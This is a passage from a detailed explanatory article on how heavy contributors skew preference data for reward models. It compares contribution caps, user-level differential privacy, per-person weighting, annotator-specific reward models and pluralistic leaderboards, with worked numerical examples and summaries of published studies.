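| 400 | 9% | 56% | 43.6% | −0.26 | 602 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 59% | 41.0% | −0.36 | 980 |
| 40 | 1% | 60% | 40.4% | −0.39 | 1,000 |

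The reward model stops favouring longer answers at a cap of about 1,333 ratings per person, because the ten heavy contributors need 13,333 ratings between them to outweigh everyone else. Optimisation makes the choice of cap matter more. With a penalty of 0.1, a cap of 2,000 would produce a language model that favours longer answers by almost 4 to 1, while a cap of 1,000 would produce one that favours shorter answers by about 2 to 1.

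The cap a project needs also depends on how divided the other volunteers are, which varies by question. If the 990 chose the longer answer 49% of the time instead of 40%, the cap would have to be below 133. With a cap of 400, the pooled rate would be 51.8%, so the data would still favor the longer answer, as the heavy contributors do.

Real projects rarely have such a clear gap between ten heavy contributors and everyone else. In the earlier quitting example, 178 of 10,000 volunteers supplied half the ratings. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 ratings per person would cut their share to 16%, but it would also remove about two thirds of the data, reducing the total from 357,000 ratings to about 113,000. Influence would spread to a larger group, as 566 people would reach the limit and supply half of the remaining ratings.

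A cap helps less when the pool is small. Suppose LAION had kept at most 400 ratings per person from Simulacra, where 50 people gave 87.4% of the 176,000 ratings. If all 50 had exceeded the cap and nobody else had, their share would still have been 47%, and LAION would have lost 76% of the ratings.

### Which ratings to keep

The easiest rule is to keep each person's first K ratings, as *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) does in its analysis. In preference data, however, people give their first ratings before they have had much practice, and on a site like Chatbot Arena those ratings may also concern models that nobody uses any more. Keeping the last K would favour whatever tastes people develop with experience. Choosing K ratings at random avoids favouring early or late ratings and, on average, preserves each person's mix of topics.

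Random selection can still remove most of the rare material. If someone gave 5,600 ratings in English and 400 in Esperanto, a random sample of 400 would include only about 27 in Esperanto. The project could keep the Esperanto ratings first, but Esperanto also has the fewest other raters to offset that person's taste.

In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared five rules for choosing which ten emails to keep from each sender at the energy company Enron. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the chosen emails, adding random noise to protect the senders' privacy. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. At the weakest privacy setting, perplexity was 28.23 with the longest emails, 28.51 with a random choice and 28.70 with the shortest. The other two rules,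 which kept the emails GPT-2 predicted best or worst before this training, gave results within that range. On book summaries, no rule was consistently best.

These differences are small, and the best-performing rule would be risky for preference data. If a project kept only each person's ratings of the longest answers, the reward model would learn little about how people judge short ones. Keeping only the ratings that agree with other people's would be worse, because it would remove the disagreement that the cap is meant to preserve.

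Some data belong to several people. An OpenAssistant comparison involves the person who wrote the prompt, those who wrote the two replies and those who ranked them. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) study this problem with emails that belong to both the sender and the recipients. Keeping as many items as possible under a per-person cap is trivial when each item has one owner, but it is NP-hard when items have several, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. In most of their tests, a simple method that adds items one at a time, as long as nobody exceeds the cap, was competitive with more elaborate ones, though it favours items with fewer owners.

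### The trade-off between bias and variance

Amin and colleagues studied how to choose K in differential privacy. A differentially private calculation gives nearly the same range of results whether or not any one person's data are included, so its output reveals little about whether that person took part. It does this by adding enough random noise to hide the biggest difference one person could make. The more each person may contribute, the more noise the result needs.

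Their simplest case is publishing the total number of ratings in a dataset. With a cap of K, the expected error is at most

K/ε + the sum, over everyone, of max(0, nᵢ − K)

where ε sets the strength of the privacy protection, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The first term is the noise, and the second counts the discarded ratings. Raising the cap by one adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one rating from each person still above the cap. It is therefore worth raising the cap as long as more than 1/ε people exceed it.

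In the running example, ten people exceed any cap between about 40 and 6,000, so raising the cap by one rating within that range recovers ten ratings. With ε = 1, each such increase adds one unit of noise, so the best cap is 6,000 and the project discards nothing. With ε = 0.05, each increase adds 20 units, so the best cap is about 40. The best cap depends on how many people exceed it and how strong the protection must be, not on how far they exceed it.

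Amin and colleagues tested their rule on MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings by 138,000 people. They compared it with fixed caps at the median and the 95th percentile of ratings per person. Neither fixed cap worked well at every privacy setting.

Amin and colleagues split the extra error in training a model into three parts. Bias arises because the capped data no longer resemble the original data. Sampling error grows as the cap leaves fewer examples, and privacy noise grows as the cap rises. In simulations with very unequal participation and ε = 1, the best cap affected only two to eight people. The total error never fell to zero, and they suspect that no amount of additional data can remove it.

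Their bound on the bias is loose. For errors measured from 0 to 1, it is twice the square root of the fraction discarded. With the cap of 400 in the running example, the bound is 1.5, which gives no guidance because the error can't exceed 1. The actual bias would be zero if everyone had the same taste.

*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) examines limiting both the size of each value and the number of values per person, and reports much lower error than an established method. This could help with scores from 1 to 10, but not with choices between two answers, which have no size to limit.

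These results don't transfer directly to reward models, because Amin and colleagues treat the uncapped data as the truth. By that standard, the cap of 400 introduces a bias of about 20 percentage points, because it moves the pooled rate from 64% to 43.6%. But if the goal is to match the average person's rate of 40.4%, the same cap removes most of the existing bias. Their analysis also gives no reason to cap anyone's contributions when no privacy noise is added.

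A project that wants to represent the average person, and adds no noise, faces a different trade-off. A high cap makes the result depend on a few people's tastes, and a low one leaves too few ratings. If heavy contributors are no different on average and individual rates have the same 20-point spread as before, the typical error of the pooled rate, in percentage points, is roughly

√(400 / effective number of contributors + 2,000 / ratings kept)

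Without a cap, the estimate's error is 3.8 points. It falls to 0.8 with a cap of 400 ratings per person and 0.7 with a cap of 40, then rises to 1.5 with a cap of one. Discarding more than half the data makes the estimate more accurate, even if the heavy contributors have different preferences. The best cap is near the number of ratings an ordinary volunteer gives, since a lower cap discards ratings without making contributors' shares more equal.

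The calculation concerns a single question, but a reward model has to learn about thousands of topics, and the discarded ratings may be the only ones on some of them. The best cap is therefore probably higher than the formula suggests.

### What user-level privacy does and does not guarantee

Ordinary differential privacy often protects single examples, which is little help to someone who supplied thousands. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) made this point about phone keyboards, where every typed word is a training example. User-level privacy instead compares training with all of a person's data to training with none of it. For any set of possible resulting models, it requires

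P(with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(without the person) + δ

and the same with the two sides exchanged, where δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

Differential privacy limits one person's influence. With ε = 1, including someone can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance δ. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows, to a factor of about 20 at ε = 3 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. Published experiments have used both of these values of ε. A person's actual influence may be far smaller than these limits.

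The guarantee is weaker for groups. For ten people, ε is effectively ten times as large, so even with ε = 1 the limit is a factor of about 22,000. In the running example, leaving out one of the heavy contributors barely changed the reward gap, but leaving out eight reversed it. A reward model could therefore satisfy a strict limit on each person's influence and still reflect the shared taste of ten people.

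User-level privacy also doesn't make people's influence equal or the result representative, and some methods may even suppress unusual tastes. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares the changes that different people's ratings would make to a reward model. At each training step, the method keeps only people whose change is close to those of at least half the people in the sample. This reduces the noise needed for privacy, but a minority with different preferences could be dropped as outliers.

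### Caps in language-model experiments

Chua and colleagues also varied the number of emails per sender. The training set had 240,173 emails, and one sender had written 5,049 of them, but the median was two per sender.

| Emails per sender | Perplexity without noise | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.00 | 30.13 | 35.67 |
| 5 | 19.88 | 28.74 | 34.26 |
| 10 | 19.53 | 28.51 | 35.23 |

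Without noise, more emails per sender always helped, but most of the improvement came between two and five. Under the strictest privacy setting, five worked better than ten. The limit was also a minimum, because the software repeated emails from senders who had fewer. With ten per sender, at least half the senders had some emails repeated, so the table doesn't show the effect of a cap alone. The table also has no row for training on all the original emails.

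In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) worked on a much larger scale, with a 350-million-parameter model, 135.8 million examples from 342,477 Stack Overflow users, and 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites. Caps of 128 examples per user and 16 articles per website, both very close to the median contributor's count, worked well across a range of computing budgets.

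Such caps can discard most of a dataset. At 128 examples each, the Stack Overflow users could supply at most 43.8 million, so the cap removed more than two thirds of the data. The news cap removed at least 80%. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, recommend setting the cap at the median as a rule of thumb, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly with different caps. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, advises that keeping more than one example per person is often better.

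The median rule seems to conflict with Amin and colleagues' warning that no fixed percentile suits every privacy setting. Charles and colleagues found that similar caps worked across the settings they tried, but they tested only two datasets. They also judged the caps by how well the model predicted new text, so the rule may not be best for representing people's preferences.

Caps can also change over time. *Click Without Compromise* (2024) sets a new cap each day in a system for measuring online advertising, based on a chosen percentile of that day's contributions per person. A rating site could do the same after a burst of publicity, though a daily cap would still let regular contributors build up large totals.

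In the closest experiment on preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with user-level privacy. They simulated 2,500 people with ten comparisons each for film reviews, and 1,800 people with 50 each for summaries of Reddit posts. On the summaries, a model trained with ε = 8 beat its starting version 63% of the time, compared with 39% for ε = 3. When they kept the total number of comparisons fixed but raised the number per person from 5 to 50, the noise needed at ε = 3 more than tripled. Everyone in each simulation gave the same number of comparisons, so there were no heavy contributors to cap.

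No published experiment appears to have trained a preference model with and without a contribution cap. Researchers could test a cap alongside retraining a reward model without the busiest users of the 2023 Chatbot Arena release. If the number of distinct queries from each user is a good estimate of their number of votes, a cap of 25 per user would reduce the 115 busiest users' share from 21% to 10% and discard only 12% of the conversations.

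### One person with several accounts

A cap applies to accounts, so a person with several can exceed it. Suppose each of the ten heavy contributors in the running example spreads their ratings over four accounts, and the project allows 400 ratings per account. Together they keep 16,000 ratings, or 29% of the data, and the pooled rate rises from 43.6% to 51.4%. The reward model again scores longer answers higher. With 15 accounts each, they would keep all 60,000 of their ratings.

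This can happen unintentionally on sites that track sessions or network addresses instead of people. Conversely, a cap would discard most of the ratings from a class or office whose members share one identifier.

Reliably capping each person's contributions requires reliable identities. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that an organisation has to keep identifiers it could otherwise delete, and must decide how they relate to real people. A method that protects privacy in the finished model can thus require collecting more personal information. Compulsory logins may also deter casual visitors, which could leave a more committed and less varied group of voters.

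Some people may open accounts just to influence a ranking. An early version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed such attacks among its security concerns and announced plans for optional logins. Studies, including Huang et al.'s *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, have found that voting sites can be deliberately manipulated. Huang et al. worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on countermeasures. The site already had rate limits, bot protection and detection of malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and tests to tell people from bots. By Huang et al.'s own analysis, the countermeasures make manipulation substantially more expensive. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes such rankings as still vulnerable and suggests that sites might need to verify voters as well as require logins.

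A contribution cap adds to these defences by forcing anyone who wants many votes to control more accounts. It does not limit the combined influence of a large group of real people who each stay under the cap.

### Small languages and discouraged volunteers

A cap lowers a heavy contributor's share only if there are enough ratings from less active contributors. Suppose five people gave all 2,000 ratings in a small language, 400 each. A cap of 40 would discard 90% of those ratings, and each person would still supply a fifth of the remaining 200.

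Limiting each person to a percentage of each language's ratings runs into a similar problem. A 10% cap requires at least ten contributors, so a language with five can't meet it. Only new contributors would make the ratings in such a language more representative, but the project could set a higher cap for small languages and publish the number of contributors to each one, so that users know when a reward model reflects five people's tastes.

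Limits during collection may also drive away the people who do most of the work. No published figures show how many volunteers leave a rating project after reaching a limit, but the loss could be serious because the same people may also write prompts, review other people's answers or help newcomers. OpenAssistant could have capped only rankings, leaving these volunteers free to do other tasks, and offered points for those instead.

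If a project caps each person's ratings after collection, it doesn't have to tell anyone to stop. But if it keeps the cap secret, volunteers may spend hundreds of hours on ratings that the project never uses. It would be more honest to tell volunteers about the cap and ask those who reach it to judge test pairs, which the project could use to check the reward model.

Public voting sites often encourage the opposite. Arena tells visitors that the more they vote, the more "reliable and representative" its leaderboard becomes. More votes make the scores more precise, and votes from people who have voted little so far also make the leaderboard more representative. But a regular's thousandth vote increases the share of someone who already had more influence than most.

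## Weighting contributors, or modelling them separately

A contribution cap discards everything above a limit. Contributor weighting keeps all the ratings and multiplies each one by a factor w that depends on who gave it, often on how many that person gave. Training then maximises

the sum, over all comparisons, of w × log P(winner preferred to loser)

Weighting needs the same information as a cap, so outsiders can't apply it to OpenAssistant's rankings or the newer Chatbot Arena releases.

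### From equal ratings to equal people

Pooled training gives every rating a weight of 1, so someone with n ratings has a total weight of n. At the other extreme, a weight of 1/n per rating gives every person a total of 1. Developers can get the same effect by repeatedly drawing a person at random and then one of that person's ratings.

A compromise follows from asking how much n ratings by one person reveal about the crowd. Suppose single ratings vary around the crowd's average with variance V. A fraction ρ of this variance comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest from whatever changes between one rating and the next. (ρ is also the correlation between two ratings by the same person.) Averaging a person's n ratings shrinks only the second part, so the average has variance

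V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = V × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An estimate that combines many people is most precise when each person's total weight is inversely proportional to this variance. The total is then n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), and each single rating gets

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, every rating has equal weight, and when ρ = 1, every person has equal total weight. For values in between, a person's total weight grows with each rating but never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, a person's total weight is 1 after one rating, 13.6 after 40, 19.1 after 400 and 19.9 after 6,000.

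The table applies the formula to the running example, in which ten people gave 6,000 ratings each and 990 people gave about 40 each.

| ρ | Ten heaviest contributors' share of the weight | Longer answer chosen | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every rating equal) | 60% | 64% | +0.58 |
| 0.001 | 18% | 47% | −0.11 |
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 41.3% | −0.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 40.6% | −0.38 |
| 1 (every person equal) | 1% | 40.4% | −0.39 |

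Even ρ = 0.001 reverses the result, because the formula multiplies ρ by nearly 6,000. A project with such prolific contributors therefore doesn't need a precise value of ρ. The choice of ρ matters more when the busiest people gave only dozens of ratings. In the 2023 Chatbot Arena release, ρ = 0.05 would cut the 115 busiest users' share from about 21% to roughly 6%, while equal weight per person would cut it to 0.9%.

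Developers can estimate ρ from the spread of people's rates. If the rates have a standard deviation of s after allowing for chance, and the overall rate is p, then ρ = s² / (p(1 − p)). The 20-point spread assumed in earlier examples corresponds to a ρ of about 0.16, and an 11-point spread to a ρ of 0.05. ρ is probably higher for questions of length or tone than for factual errors, so using a single value for a whole dataset is a simplification.

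### One-time visitors make equal weighting noisy

Unequal weights waste some of the data. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This has the same form as the effective number of contributors, with the weights of ratings in place of people's shares. In the running example, giving each person equal weight reduces 100,000 ratings to an effective 40,800, about as many as a cap of 40 would keep.

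The loss is greater when many people give only one rating. In the earlier quitting example, 10,000 volunteers gave 357,000 ratings, and half of them quit after their first. The last column below gives the typical error in the crowd's average, assuming a ρ of 0.05 and no difference in taste between busy and occasional volunteers.

| Weighting | Kish's effective sample size | Weight of the 178 busiest people | Weight of the 5,000 one-time visitors | Typical error, in percentage points |
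|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating equal | 357,000 | 50% | 1.4% | 0.49 |
| Compromise, ρ = 0.05 | 78,000 | 9% | 13% | 0.25 |
| Every person equal | 16,300 | 1.8% | 50% | 0.40 |

Under equal weight per person, 5,000 ratings from people who rated only once carry as much weight as the other 352,000 ratings combined. Kish's effective sample size is highest for pooled training only because it counts a person's thousandth rating as new evidence about the crowd. When the error estimate accounts for people repeating their own tastes, the compromise between pooling and equal weight per person is the most precise of the three.

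All three errors are small for a question that everyone answers, but a reward model has to learn about many topics. On a topic that only one volunteer in a hundred has rated, each error would be ten times as large, and the difference between 2.5 and 4 points could matter.

Equal weight per person also makes throwaway accounts more powerful. To reverse the running example's preference for shorter answers, someone would need 192 new accounts, each casting one vote for a longer answer. With the compromise at ρ = 0.05, they would need about 2,570. A project that can't verify accounts has a good reason to avoid the 1/n rule.

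### Whose average each scheme estimates

The reward model learns the average rating if every rating has equal weight, and the taste of the average contributor if every person does. Contributors include people who gave one rating and left, but not those who signed up and never rated anything.

The compromise also estimates the average contributor's taste, provided that taste is unrelated to activity. If the two are related, the estimate leans somewhat towards active people, since a regular can have up to 1/ρ times the weight of a one-time visitor. Developers who suspect such a relationship can choose a larger ρ than the one estimated from the data, though this makes the result noisier.

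None of these schemes makes volunteers represent the public. OpenAssistant's survey respondents were mostly young men, and weights based on activity can't bring in people who never joined. Pollsters deal with such gaps by weighting people by characteristics such as sex. If women are 11% of a project's raters and half of the public, each woman's ratings would need a weight of about 4.5 and each man's about 0.56. By Kish's formula, this would shrink the effective sample to 39% of its actual size. Even then, the women who volunteer to rate chatbots may differ from other women in ways that the project's data doesn't capture.

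### The published comparison of weighting by person

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared weighting each case equally with weighting each annotator equally. The researchers examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the cases by probable cause, such as having no real preference or misreading the task, and calculated the average gap between scores in each category.

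Weighting by annotator changed each category's average by at most 0.4 points. The average across all 44 cases fell more, from 35.0 to 33.2, which means people with several such cases tended to have larger gaps. These figures measure how far people contradicted themselves, so they don't show how weighting would change a reward model. The paper doesn't report how many people accounted for the 44 cases. If most had only one or two, the weighted and unweighted averages were bound to be close.

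The paper also found, more dramatically, that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This result doesn't concern heavy contributors either, because it comes from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings to which people appear to have contributed almost equally. The evidence for this is that, for each of seven pairs of similar prompts, 90 to 100 of the 100 annotators rated both.

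The size of that effect is also uncertain. An appendix describes a simulation with panels of five annotators, in which the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. It doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% or give the number of verdicts that would have changed with a random half. Some verdicts may have changed simply because people were almost evenly split on those prompts.

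### Weighting people by estimated reliability

Volunteer science projects such as Galaxy Zoo have given more weight to people whose answers agree with the consensus. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a standard method for this in 1979. It starts with the majority answer to each question and estimates how often each person gives it. It then recalculates the answers, giving accurate people more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

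In the simplest version, there are two possible answers, each person has a single accuracy *a*, and their vote has a weight of log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one person with 90% accuracy outvotes five with 60%. This works well if there is a correct answer and people's errors are independent.

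With preferences, the method can score a shared taste as accuracy. Suppose five people judge each pair. Three belong to a core that chooses the longer answer 80% of the time, and the other two choose it 40% of the time.

| | Core members' agreement with the result | Others' agreement with the result | Pairs won by the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 79% | 57% | 77% |
| After reweighting by agreement | 84% | 42% | 90% |

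After one round of reweighting, each core member's vote counts more than four times as much as a vote from either of the other two people, so the result always follows the core's majority. The other two now appear less accurate than a coin flip, although none of the five has made a mistake. In the next round, the formula would give those two negative weights, so their votes for the shorter answer would count as evidence for the longer one.

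Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a similar filter for ordinary chatbot users. Each user compares answers from a stronger model and a weaker one. If the population prefers the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

An attentive user (η = 1) chooses each model at the population's rate, and a user who clicks at random (η = 0) chooses each model half the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness is distributed among users, then estimates each user's level. The developers train only on the most attentive users' choices.

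In simulations with 400 users who each judged 50 pairs, keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points in all four main tests. The gain disappeared when both answers in a pair came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then choose alike.

The simulated users differed in attentiveness but not in taste. Real users could prefer the weaker model's answers because they are shorter. If the population chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, a user who chooses it 50% of the time gets an η of zero, however carefully they read. A user who consistently prefers the weaker model also gets zero, because η can't be negative. Cai and Li recognise that people may ask about different subjects and suggest estimating μ separately for each subject, which would help with differences in topic but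 not in taste.

Checking people against their own earlier answers is fairer to minorities. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators some items twice and multiplying each person's part of the training objective by a consistency score. Someone with unusual but stable tastes would keep full weight. But the method suits paid annotators better than volunteers. A reliable score takes 15 to 20 repeated items per person. If repeats make up 5–8% of the work, each person has to complete roughly 200 to 400 ratings, far more than most visitors to a voting site do.

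Weighting contributors by consistency isn't neutral either. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, so someone who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones could be scored as inconsistent.

### A reward model with a term for each annotator

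Instead of choosing weights in advance, developers can build differences between people into the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a common form, which gives each annotator a reliability factor β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The inputs are the usual comparisons plus an identifier for each annotator. Training fits the shared scores r and each annotator's β together. If A scores one point higher than B, an annotator with β = 1 prefers A 73% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 only 52% of the time.

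A reliability factor can make concentration worse. Suppose the running example has one β for the ten heavy contributors and another for the other 990 people, and neither can be negative. The shared scores can favour only one length, so the group that disagrees gets a β of zero, as if it chose at random. The model fits the data much better when the scores favour longer answers, because the ten's 80% preference for them is easier to predict than the others' 60% preference for shorter ones. The ten would need only about 4,200 ratings between them to produce this result, compared with 13,333 under pooled training. Weighting each person equally while fitting the model would reverse it.

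A single β per person also can't represent someone who judges code carefully but poetry carelessly. Liu and colleagues mention models in which reliability depends on the type of prompt or on the annotator's background. Other models score answers separately for each person or group, using information about the annotator and features of the answer. These personalised reward models can learn that the ten like long answers and that other people don't.

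They learn far more about some people than others. In the simplest statistical version, the model estimates a person's taste by mixing their own average with the crowd's. A person's own ratings get a share of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, that share is 5% for a one-time visitor, 68% for someone with 40 ratings and over 99% for someone with 6,000. Heavy contributors therefore get a model based mostly on their own ratings, while one-time visitors get one close to the average.

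Developers can use each person's own scores if the chatbot can identify its user, but they must combine the scores into one if it gives everyone the same kind of answer. In the running example, averaging the reward gaps over people gives −0.39, which favours shorter answers, whereas averaging them over ratings would favour longer ones. Modelling people separately therefore postpones the choice of weights. Liu and colleagues consider deciding what to estimate a central challenge for statisticians.

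### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators instead of one for everyone. The groups are either known in advance or inferred by clustering annotators' choices. The method then trains the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' average scores, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

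The number of ratings a group supplied affects how well its reward model works, but not how much the group counts in the second step. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) shows that this becomes a problem for small groups. In one test on film reviews, a majority preferred positive text and a minority preferred concise text. The trained model served both groups about equally well only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

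Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups have much in common. It uses everyone's comparisons to learn a shared set of features, such as clarity or brevity, and each group's comparisons to learn how much that group values each one. The final step is the same as in MaxMin-RLHF. In theory, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size rather than the group's.

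The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted short answers, and the minority mainly wanted answers that ask guiding questions. The table gives the average score by the minority's own standard.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
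|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Training on the true preferences | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. With 15% or 20% of the mathematics data, separate reward models worked better, perhaps because the groups had enough data of their own and the shared features hindered them. Formulas and other models generated all the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether real volunteers fall into such clear groups.

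Both methods could help in a concentrated dataset if the heavy contributors outweighed an identifiable group, such as the speakers of a small language. But the methods can also give a small core of contributors too much influence. If clustering put the running example's ten heavy contributors in one group and the other 990 people in another, the two groups would have equal influence. If each group's scores were centred on zero, and long and short answers were equally likely at the start, the best policy would give long answers half the time.

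### Leaderboards that represent minorities

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for rankings. In one example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The Bradley–Terry model ranks a, b and c highest, even though 40% of users like those three least.

Their goal is a ranking in which, for every k, at most 1/k of the users prefer some excluded model to everything in the top k. The example fails for k = 3, because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. The method builds a list of k models in steps:

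1. It draws users at random and asks each one to compare selected pairs of models.
2. It chooses a few models that suit a large share of these users.
3. It sets aside the people whom those models serve well and chooses a smaller set for the rest.
4. It repeats the third step until the list is full.

The method turns such lists into a ranking by building lists of increasing size, such as one, two, four and eight models, and stacking them.

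The mathematical guarantee is weak. For a single list, it limits the dissatisfied share to slightly more than 16/k, which is over 100% for a top ten and therefore guarantees nothing. The limit is four times as high for a ranking. The method did much better in simulations based on LMArena's release of 140,000 votes. The ordinary ranking missed the goal for the top four or five models in some settings, while both versions of the new method met it for every k. The method has to choose which pairs each user compares, so the researchers couldn't run it on the recorded votes and simulated users whose tastes clustered around the 20 largest categories of prompt.

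Heavy contributors can't gain influence here by voting more, because the method samples people and limits how many comparisons each one makes. It must recognise each person while they are answering. If it sampled visits instead of people, regulars would again appear more often. The number of comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to k, so casual visitors may leave before finishing. Haghtalab and colleagues leave fair representation in existing datasets, where people have already contributed different amounts, to future research.

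A related proposal replaces the ranking with a set of recommended models and a probability of using each. In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided LMArena votes into four groups by prompt language and chose the probabilities that gave the best win rate in the worst-served group. Their method spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, while a method based on the pooled votes picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

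This method needs a group label for each vote but no voter identities. It can stop a large language community from outvoting a small one. Within each language, though, every vote counts equally, so a few frequent voters could still decide the result for a small language.

### Should each person, hour or use count equally?

The best argument for counting people equally is that a reward model affects many people who never rated anything. Having more free time doesn't give someone a better claim to decide how a chatbot should talk to everyone else. Free time is also unevenly distributed, so weighting every rating equally favours people without long working hours or children to look after. Extra ratings from one person may improve the answer to a factual question, but they don't make that person's taste for long answers more legitimate.

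Supporters of counting effort can reply that volunteer projects exist because some people do most of the work. Those people have read the guidelines and compared answers that others skipped, and many would resent having the same influence as someone who submitted one rating. Counting hours would also be fairer than counting ratings. If one person gives 6,000 ratings at ten seconds each and another gives 400 at two and a half minutes each, both have worked for nearly 17 hours, but pooled training gives the first 15 times as much influence. In practice, though, a website can't easily tell whether someone is reading carefully or has just left the page open.

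A developer who wants the largest number of satisfactory answers should give frequent users more weight. If one person asks a chatbot 200 questions a month and another asks one, a recurring flaw in its answers affects the first person far more often. Votes collected during ordinary chats, as on Arena since March 2026, come close to this weighting automatically. Ratings from a volunteer drive don't, because the number each person submits reflects how much they enjoy rating rather than how often they use a chatbot.

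Counting uses gives less influence to people who dislike the answers, because they use the chatbot less, and the next version then suits them even less. It also lets a small group, such as the one behind most of WildChat's requests for fiction, define what the product is for.

A project could combine two of these principles by weighting topics according to how often people ask about them and giving people equal or nearly equal weight within each topic. Frequent users would then determine how much weight programming gets, but a programmer with 6,000 ratings would have little more influence than one with 40 over how long a programming answer should be. This seems the most defensible choice for a general-purpose chatbot, with the compromise formula replacing strict equality wherever many people have rated only once. A leaderboard that claims to show what people prefer has less reason to weight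 by usage and should stay closer to equal weight per person.
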